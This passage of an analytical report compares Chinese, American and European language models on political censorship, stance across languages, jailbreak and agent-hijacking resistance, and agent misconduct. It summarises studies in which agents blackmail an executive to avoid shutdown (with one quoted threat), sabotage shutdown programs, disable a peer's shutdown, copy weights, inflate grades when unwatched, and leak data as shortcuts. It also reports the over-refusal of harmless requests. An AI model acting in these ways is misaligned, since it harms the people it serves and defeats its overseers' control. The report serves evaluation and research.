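One comparison covers 30 less sensitive questions, such as those on Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and the social credit system. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and their answers were about as long as those of every American model except GPT-4o. Weak technology or different customers should have affected all the questions, so this result counts against both explanations. It counts much less against the training-data explanation, because the researchers confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that information about it was available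 on Baidu, a censored search engine. The censored web therefore still has plenty of text on these 30 questions, and a model trained on that text would do better on them even if no regulator had reviewed it.

The English comparison deals with training data more directly. English text about Tank Man is plentiful, so if gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals, the models should mostly stop refusing in English. The Chinese models did refuse less in English, but the drop was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. (This comparison leaves out Ernie Bot, which the team tested only in Chinese.)

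The timing is also consistent with an effect of regulation. The ChatGLM version tested was released before the Measures took effect and refused 10% of the questions, while the three later models each refused at least 32%. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate, and it is the only model in the comparison that predates the Measures.

Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation still seems the most likely main cause. BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom refused questions about leaders and policies. This roughly matches the order of priorities one would expect from the rules, and it is hard to see why customers' preferences would produce the same order.

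### Stance in English and Chinese

A model that answers a political question can still take sides. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 to write letters, reports, plots and other texts about 60 political issues, 30 concerning China taken from American news and 30 concerning the United States taken from Chinese news. Combining each issue with 100 request templates, three framings and two languages gave 36,000 prompts per model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text as a refusal or as one of five stances, from only favourable to only critical.

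On the issues concerning China, the results were:

| Model | Only favourable: English / Chinese | Mostly or only critical: English / Chinese | Refused: English / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% / 22.1% | 33.4% / 17.9% | 1.4% / 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% / 16.7% | 39.7% / 32.6% | 1.5% / 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% / 30.2% | 34.1% / 14.8% | 0.5% / 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 6.3% / 29.5% | 27.1% / 10.8% | 1.7% / 5.3% |

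In English, DeepSeek was about as critical as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini in Chinese was more favourable and less critical than either Chinese model in English. For anyone worried about a pro-Beijing slant, the language people will use therefore matters as well as who made the model.

Lim and Röttger compared the two influences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If P and Q are the shares of texts in each category for two groups, M is their average and H is entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), then

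JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. If one group's texts are half neutral and half critical, and the other's are 80% neutral and 20% critical, the divergence is 0.073 with base-2 logarithms. Averaged over the 60 issues, switching language produced a divergence of 0.0663, and switching between American and Chinese models produced one of 0.0559. Language therefore mattered more overall, but by less than a fifth. The difference comes from issues concerning China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance. On many American issues, such as US influence in Latin America, the model's origin mattered more.

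The paper's summary that Chinese prompts disfavour the United States holds for only half of its models. On the American issues, switching to Chinese raised the share of critical texts from about 19% to 30% for both DeepSeek and Qwen, but slightly lowered it for GPT-4o-mini and Llama. These totals measure attitudes towards the United States only roughly, because one of the "American" issues is closer cooperation between China and Russia against it, and a text favouring such cooperation is hardly pro-American.

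Other tests of Chinese models found larger effects of language. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese result was about the same as for DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. These scores measure agreement rather than refusals, although CAISI calls them censorship rates, so Kimi's 26% can't be compared with the 36% of Pan and Xu's questions that the DeepSeek model refused. They also aren't comparable with the scores in CAISI's earlier report on DeepSeek, because CAISI has since expanded the question set.

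*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini on 1,200 general questions derived from news stories by removing names and places. DeepSeek-R1's answers contained the most state propaganda in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, less in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan, and almost none in English. The study counted even a faint trace on any of five scales as propaganda, but it applied this low threshold equally to all three versions.

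### Refusals follow the developer, tone follows the language

Pan and Xu found that origin mattered more than language, whereas Lim and Röttger found the reverse. Much of this apparent conflict arises because Pan and Xu counted refusals, while Lim and Röttger measured stance. The American models refused almost nothing in Pan and Xu's test, so changing the language could hardly lower their refusal rate. Stance has no such lower limit, and in Lim and Röttger's later study the tone of all four models, including the American ones, shifted with the language.

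The tasks differed as well. Lim and Röttger's prompts drew few refusals even from the Chinese models, probably because asking for a novel about Chinese work culture is less risky than asking about Tank Man. The age of the models may matter, but less than it first appears, since three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, yet the newer DeepSeek had the second-highest refusal rate. Newer models may also omit more information even as they refuse less often. Noels and colleagues found that Ernie 4.0 Turbo seldom refused to describe Chinese political figures but often omitted facts that most other models mentioned.

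The evidence best fits a pattern in which refusals depend mostly on the developer and tone depends mostly on the language. One would expect this if refusals come from post-training and filters, which each company controls, and tone comes largely from web text that companies have in common. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes research in *Nature* that found signs of Chinese state media in the training of both GPT and Claude models. Lim and Röttger mention that DeepSeek at first answered candidly about Tiananmen Square and later refused. A gap in its training text could not explain that change.

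Asking in English does not guarantee a frank answer. When the China Media Project asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek R1-0528 named none and instead described the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures. Qwen 3 named some. The Chinese standard requires tests in every language a service supports, so the lighter restrictions in English suggest that companies or the regulator care most about what people read in Chinese.

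### American models and other countries' speech laws

American models are also reluctant to criticise some governments, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders, institutions and governments in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The board sent every request in English from Australia and turned off the cloud providers' extra filters.

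On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the free ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Developer's bloc | Refused, free places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
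| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The overall average implies that the eight American models together refused about 34% of requests about restrictive places, compared with about 33% for the two DeepSeek models. Country of origin therefore made almost no difference on this test, while two Google models differed by 30 points.

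The board is concerned that models are spreading repressive speech laws beyond the countries that passed them. Some refusals fit this account. For example, Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws, which ban insults to a monarch, when it declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand. The results for Turkey fit poorly, since Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each produced all five flyers requested against President Erdoğan. As the board warns, the models' own explanations don't help show why they refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five flyers against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it makes no such material about any political leader, but produced all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

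Caution about users' safety would produce much the same pattern as deference to governments. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, and being caught with a flyer is more dangerous. When they advised against protesting in restrictive places, they often mentioned legal or physical danger rather than the government's merits. The board doesn't identify the cause. Its countries also differ in many ways besides their laws, and five on each side are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

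Taiwan has free speech but drew unusually many refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with free speech. The board's table on Taiwan appears to mislabel six other models, because its figures match the rates elsewhere in the report only if the DeepSeek and Gemini rows are swapped and the two GPT rows are swapped. With that correction, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25% of requests about Taiwan and 2.6% of those about the other places with free speech, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

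### European models

Pan and Xu, Lim and Röttger, CAISI and the Oversight Board tested no European models. The main evidence on Mistral's refusals comes from Noels and colleagues at Ghent University, who analysed what 14 models from 2024 wrote about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Among the Western models, Mistral Large refused second most often, after Gemini with its default safety filters on. Refusals were rare overall, at 3.3% of about 156,000 replies, and some of Mistral's may reflect a lack of knowledge. For example, when asked about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's companion, it replied that it relied on data up to 2023. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but Noels and colleagues report no similar pattern for Mistral with French or European figures.

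The descriptions came from an earlier project, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which examined the moral judgements in them. These judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. The paper concludes that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview. The differences between languages are hard to reconcile with this, because a model has the same creators in Arabic as in French. Models also differed within each bloc. American models differed over progressive values, and Chinese models differed according to whether they were aimed at domestic or foreign users.

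MÖVE covers far more European models. Dalerci and colleagues, who work for the German state printing company Bundesdruckerei, tested 39 models in German, of which 16 were European, 18 American and 5 Chinese. They separately measured what the models know about German politics and how the models talk about constitutional values.

In the knowledge test, each model had to say whether a party would agree with, disagree with or be neutral on a proposition. The correct answers came from Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that helps voters compare parties, and covered 4,788 positions by 64 parties in four federal elections. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini tied for first with 67.1% correct. The best European model, Mistral Small 3.1, got 64.5%, and the median for small European models was 31.2%, about what random guessing would give. Buying a European model would therefore not give a German ministry better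 knowledge of German parties. The test does not measure which party a model favours.

For the values test, each model wrote talk-show statements about eight values from the German constitution, such as human dignity, equality and freedom. A judge model gave 2 points to a statement wholly in favour, 1 to a balanced one and 0 to one wholly against, and the team rescaled the totals from 0 to 1. Most scores were high in every bloc. The clearest difference was on freedom, where the median was 0.83 for European models and 0.67 for Chinese ones. A model would score 0.67 if a third of its statements were wholly in favour of freedom and the rest were balanced, so the lower median needn't mean that Chinese models oppose freedom.

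A second scoring method, a classifier trained on German parties' own statements, also put European models ahead on most values, but it ranked individual models very differently. DeepSeek R1's average over all eight values fell from 0.964 under the first method to 0.588 under the second. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest average, 0.536, and the Swiss Apertus 8B had the highest, 0.904. The European lead is suggestive at best, because only five Chinese models were tested and the two methods disagreed so much. A higher score also means more one-sided praise, which a ministry may not want from a model that drafts its briefings.

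## Resistance to misuse and to agent hijacking

Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, while American products usually refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens. However, the only American models in the US government's comparisons are from OpenAI and Anthropic. A benchmark that also covered xAI's Grok found much larger differences within each country than between the two.

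### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking

The simplest test is to send a model plainly harmful requests and count how many it answers. A harder version adds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are public, and testers often try dozens and report the one that works best on each model, since an attacker needs only one that works. Some testers also score how much relevant detail an answer gives, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless.

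In agent hijacking, an attacker targets an honest user by placing instructions in an email, file or web page that the user's agent will read. Testers count how often the agent carries them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives only limited protection, because an instruction such as "forward this file" is harmless in most settings. The refusal results are therefore more relevant to a government worried about terrorists, and the hijacking results to a bank that gives an agent access to its email.

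Someone who downloads an open model gets the refusals trained into its weights but not the developer's filters, which run on the developer's servers. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running such a model themselves must supply their own monitoring and access controls. A malicious user would have no reason to add these safeguards. People can also remove the trained refusals, which is why the US testing centre CAISI treats its results for open models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse.

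### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found the largest gaps between the two countries' models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

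Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent would want to know the absolute rates, since a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

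The research group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that its attacks on a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude Opus (4.6 to 4.8) and other Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

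To test hijacking, CAISI ran each model as an office agent with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 public attacks in practice scenarios, then used the most effective ones for each model in new scenarios. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. Public attacks are a fairly easy test because developers can train against them, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence about hijacking in general because it covered only one malicious task.

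GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse depended on the subject and the wording. CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models did, but much more often and in more detail than the American models did.

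CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and it refused none of them. With only ten tasks, a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still accept all ten about one time in eighteen. But testers later got the same result with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

CAISI suggests that GLM-5.2's safeguards fully work only when a request is openly malicious. Security staff also build exploits, to learn how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused to help build them would hinder defenders as well as attackers. A developer can try to tell the two groups apart by checking who the customer is, but only if the model runs on the developer's servers.

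### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The US centre (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. The assessment can't show whether American products would have refused, because the two institutes turned off the American companies' filters to measure what the models could do. It reported no results on hijacking or biology.

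Missing safeguards matter more in a more capable model, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In the institutes' tests on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

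Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was closer to the frontier. Z.ai considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

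The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the test. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic and Irregular differ more on how capable the model is. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

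### ActBench and the differences within each country

CAISI took all its American comparison models for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTBENCH*, covered more developers. They tested 15 models, five American and ten Chinese, as office agents in the same open-source agent program, OpenClaw. Each model faced 300 hostile cases three times. An attack succeeded if the agent did nearly everything the attacker wanted, such as disclosing protected data or running an unauthorised command. These are the results for the most resistant model from each developer, except that DeepSeek is represented by its larger model, V4 Pro:

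| Model | Developer's bloc | Successful attacks | Cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | China | 25.0% | 36.3% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 (Tencent) | China | 30.0% | 41.7% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 37.8% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | China | 39.2% | 54.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 42.8% | 54.0% |
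| Grok 4.5 | United States | 83.9% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.4% | 98.7% |

Hijacking success rates differed by about 10 points between Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by 74 points between Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Over all 15 models, the median rate was 37.8% for the American models and about 42.5% for the Chinese ones. That difference of about 5 points is small compared with the range within each country, 74 points for the American models and 69 for the Chinese, so a model's origin was a poor guide to how easily someone could hijack it.

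The resistant models were not just doing less work, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 each met 93.8% of the task requirements on matched cases without an attack. The agent program mattered less than the model. When the team ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in six programs, the success rate ranged from 73.7% to 94.4%.

A model's generation also mattered more than its country. The rate fell from 70.4% for Kimi K2.6 to 35.7% for Kimi K3, and from 75.4% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 25.0% for MiniMax-M3.

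The last column of the table matters because a real attacker can try again. At least one of three attempts against Claude succeeded in 13.7% of cases. If Claude's failures had been spread evenly and at random over the cases, that figure would have been about 27%, so the failures were concentrated in particular cases.

GLM-5.2's 42.8% on ActBench does not necessarily contradict CAISI's finding that public attacks never hijacked it, because Yao and colleagues kept revising attacks that failed. This makes their test closer to CAISI's automated search, where GLM-5.2 did less well. ActBench also covers a wider set of harms, including false reports that a task is finished.

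People working by hand can also hijack leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. The more capable models were not always harder to hijack.

### An American agency grading rivals

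CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and is not a neutral party. NIST's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing the DeepSeek study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The Washington think tank CNAS wants the department to publish a risk assessment, covering jailbreaks and hijacking, within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese editors who translated CNAS's report warned that it reflected an American outlook and not objective fact, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026).

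There is little sign that CAISI's individual results are wrong. It published the favourable findings on GLM-5.2 along with the unfavourable ones. The ActBench team, most of whom work at Chinese universities or for the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, also found Claude the most resistant model and DeepSeek V4 Pro the least. CAISI's choice of comparison models is easier to criticise. If it had compared a DeepSeek model with Grok, it might have found only a small gap in hijacking rates.

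### Filters on one side only

The more serious objection is that CAISI tests closed products with their filters and open models without them. In the safeguard and hijacking tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the Claude and GPT models as the public gets them, with filters. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and added no filters. It did not test Z.ai's own service and acknowledges that results there might differ.

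This comparison is a reasonable way to find out how much help a criminal could get from each product, since a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude. But it is poor evidence about whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, because some of the American refusals may come from the filters.

The DeepSeek study partly avoids the problem, because OpenAI's gpt-oss also has open weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, which can only be true of gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed. If the 8% figure for American models under a jailbreak is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94%, so on that assumption filters explain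 only a small part of the gap. The assumption may be wrong, and the calculation doesn't cover newer models.

Filters can also distort results for open models. Anzen Research, which independently audited Kimi K3, cautions that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A study that tests a Chinese model through a hosting company may therefore attribute refusals to the model that would not occur in a downloaded copy.

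### What Chinese testers ask

Shanghai AI Laboratory, the consultancy Concordia AI and CAICT, a state research academy for information technology, are among the Chinese institutions that run their own tests. CAICT's programme has run since April 2024, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Companies register their models, and CAICT issues certificates. Ding summarises an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan says Chinese rules don't require developers to attack their own models regularly to find weaknesses.

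In July 2025 CAICT graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, mainly on how safe they were as coding tools. It rated one model "controllable" risk (its best category), three low risk, nine medium and two high. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. That means the rate tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less alarming than one from 30% to 90%. CAICT did not name the model, and it anonymises most of its results, so nobody can compare them with CAISI's.

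The two sides also disagree on what counts as a failure. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive" categories and called this a new kind of content security risk. If those categories include politics, as China's content rules do, a model that reasoned frankly about Tiananmen Square would do worse on CAICT's test and better on CAISI's.

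Even so, Chinese and American testers have both found DeepSeek's models easy to misdirect. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese group, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several respects but still followed deceptive instructions during long tasks. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it may behave worse in normal use. Fangcun's results and ActBench's also suggest that newer Chinese models are usually more resistant than older ones. GLM-5.3 may be an exception, although Anthropic may just have used stronger techniques on it than the public jailbreaks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2.

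### No comparable results for Mistral

ActBench, CAISI's two evaluations and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 all leave out European models. They therefore don't show whether a European company would be safer from hijacking with Mistral than with Qwen or Kimi. When Mistral publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters, just as with a Chinese model whose weights are public. ActBench would be a good place to start testing European models, because its cases are public and its results already cover eight American and Chinese developers besides DeepSeek.

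## Deception, sabotage and cheating by agents

An agent can do harm that nobody asked for, even without an attacker to jailbreak or hijack it. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test scenario, American models and a Chinese one blackmailed an executive at fairly similar rates to avoid being shut down. When an auditor ran the scenario on a mostly newer set of models in August 2026, DeepSeek's model blackmailed nearly every time and Anthropic's never did. Other tests find wide differences between models from the same country. Almost none of these tests include a European model.

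### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It could accept the shutdown or use the affair to try to stop it. In a message quoted by VentureBeat, Claude threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others, and wrote: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

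Most of the 2025 rates below come from Fortune (2025), and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. The 2026 rates come from *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which ran the scenario 100 times for each row.

| Model | Developer's bloc | Reported | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | June 2025 | 96% |
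| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | June 2025 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | June 2025 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | June 2025 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | June 2025 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | June 2025 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | August 2026 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights, no filter, reasoning off) | China | August 2026 | 22–26% |
| GPT-4o | United States | August 2026 | 13% |
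| Kimi K3 (Moonshot's service, reasoning on) | China | August 2026 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | August 2026 | 0% |

In 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate of the six models, at 79%, but the next lowest was 80%, and it would take more than 10,000 runs per model to tell those rates apart reliably. Claude's high rate may be partly due to the test, since The Decoder notes that the scenarios were tailored to Anthropic's models. The test also suited some models poorly. Particle.news reports that in adapted versions OpenAI's o3 blackmailed 9% of the time, its o4-mini 1% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 12%. The gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 is 79 points, which is large for two models from one company, though the changes to the test may explain part of it.

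The 2026 results suggest that the similarity seen in 2025 was temporary. The Claude and DeepSeek models were 17 points apart in the first test and 98 points apart in the second. The tests used different models and slightly different set-ups, so the figures don't measure a trend exactly. Anthropic also had a strong reason to train later models against this scenario, which had embarrassed it in the press. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score therefore shows that a developer can get rid of blackmail in this scenario, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in others. Newer models also don't always behave better. GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1 but blackmailed far less.

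### Kimi K3's two sets of scores

Agarwal tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in two set-ups. The first used Moonshot's own servers, with the model's reasoning on and the company's filter active. In the second, the cloud company Together ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. The blackmail rate was 4% in the first set-up and 22% or 26% in the second, depending on the scoring method. Compared with GPT-4o, Kimi K3 looked safer on Moonshot's service but more dangerous when Together ran the weights.

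The other scores moved at least as much. On MASK, which tests whether a model still says what it believes when it has a reason to lie, Kimi K3 scored 0.94 on Moonshot's service and 0.51 on Together's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85, GPT-4o 0.54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.43, so Kimi K3 was the most honest of the four on Moonshot's service but slightly less honest than GPT-4o on Together's. When Agarwal asked Kimi K3 to persuade someone to undermine human control of AI, it tried 7% of the time on Moonshot's service and 95% on Together's.

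The host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed together, so the audit can't show which of them mattered. The filter is a likely cause. On Moonshot's service, Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests, against 4% for the bare weights. Agarwal attributes the difference to the filter, which often returned an empty reply. Because an empty reply can't contain blackmail or lies, a low rate of such behavior on the filtered service may be weak evidence about the model itself, although it is still the right figure for a company that plans to use that service.

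### A shared disposition or a leading scenario?

If every model in a test had blackmailed at the same rate, the cause might be a shared disposition, such as a tendency to protect themselves, or it might be the scenario itself. The emails in the test contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, and a model trained on a lot of fiction can predict how such a story ends. Any capable model might then write that ending, whatever it would do in other situations.

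Researchers have to vary the scenario to distinguish these explanations. If the models share a tendency to protect themselves, they should still do it when the means are different and when the prompt puts less pressure on them. If the scenario is responsible, the behaviour should mostly disappear when the details change.

A different shutdown test gave nearly the opposite ranking. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a model could sabotage the program that was about to turn it off. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs, while Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never did. When told to allow the shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but three OpenAI reasoning models still sometimes sabotaged the program. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in 96% of runs and o3 had rarely done so. A general drive for self-preservation, equally strong in all these models, would not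 produce this result.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on prompts that stress how important it is for the model to achieve its goal. When the researchers reduced the pressure by removing that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. They also found that companies almost never write such prompts in practice.

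Chen, Su and colleagues varied the scenario far more widely. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, had a language model generate 1,396 workplace scenarios, each with a motive for misconduct, a harmful act within reach and a safe way out. No one in the scenarios requests anything harmful. They then ran 21 models as agents with tools and had GPT-4o judge what each one did. The agents took the harmful action in 20.9% of cases on average, but the rate depended heavily on the type of harm:

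| Harmful action | Average rate over 21 models |
|---|---|
| Disclosing sensitive data | 41.5% |
| Deception | 37.0% |
| Blackmail | 0.3% |

Agents thus appear to blackmail at rates of 80% or more only in scenarios built to bring it out, but they take ordinary shortcuts without such scenarios. The agents misbehaved most when the motive was saving effort (26.0%) and less when it was resisting a shutdown or restriction (15.8%). In a typical case, an agent at an overwhelmed hospital uploads patient records to an outside service because it would be faster. Such shortcuts are probably more relevant than blackmail to a company choosing between suppliers.

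Chinese and American models also share this weakness. DeepSeek's models averaged 24.1%, Meta's Llama models 23.7% and the Claude models 17.4%. Claude 4.5 had the best single result, at 10.7%. DeepSeek's average is much closer to Llama's than Llama's is to Claude's.

The study also supports the earlier suspicion that a model's answers to moral questions are a poor guide to how it behaves. When Chen and colleagues described the scenario to GPT-4.1 and asked it to judge the harmful action, it answered wrongly 3.25% of the time. It chose that action over the safe one 13.5% of the time, and took it 20% of the time when it had to act for itself.

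### Protecting other models

A tendency to protect other AI systems is the best candidate for a disposition that the two countries' models share. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had each model work for a fictional AI company, where it graded another model or managed the server that held the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the agent to prevent the shutdown, and Kahn reports that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

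All eight models listed in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* protected another model at least some of the time. Five were American (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were Chinese (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). They raised its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Some cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching.

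The models protected their peers in very different ways. In 99.7% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out the task, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. Counting both sabotage and open refusal as "peer preservation" makes the models look more alike than they are, because a supervisor can deal with an agent that objects but may not notice secretly altered grades.

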